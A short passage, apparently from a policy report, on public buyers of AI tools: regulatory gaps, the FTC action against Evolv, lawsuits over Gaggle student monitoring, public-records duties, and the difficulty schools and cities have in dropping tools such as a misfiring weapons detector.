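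The FDA examines some medical software before sale, but no regulator has to examine a school scanner or a city chatbot. The FTC acted against Evolv two years after the stabbing. Public buyers have legal duties that private hospitals mostly lack, because the Constitution limits what governments may do. Students and parents in Arizona and Kansas have sued their districts over Gaggle, software that scans students' accounts for signs of danger, arguing that it violates their constitutional rights. Governments also have to release many records, including emails, that a private hospital could normally keep private. Much of what is known about the purchases in Charlotte and Louisville comes from emails that reporters obtained.

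Public buyers often find it hard to stop using a tool. Schools could not cancel their Evolv contracts early, and city employees struggled to switch off AI features built into software they needed every day. A school that removes a weapons scanner may also have to explain to parents why it is taking away a safety measure, even one that works badly. Still, one city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, and in November 2026 a Pennsylvania high school switched off a different AI weapons detector that kept mistaking everyday items for guns (TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026)). The school was one of several that had agreed to help train the detector.
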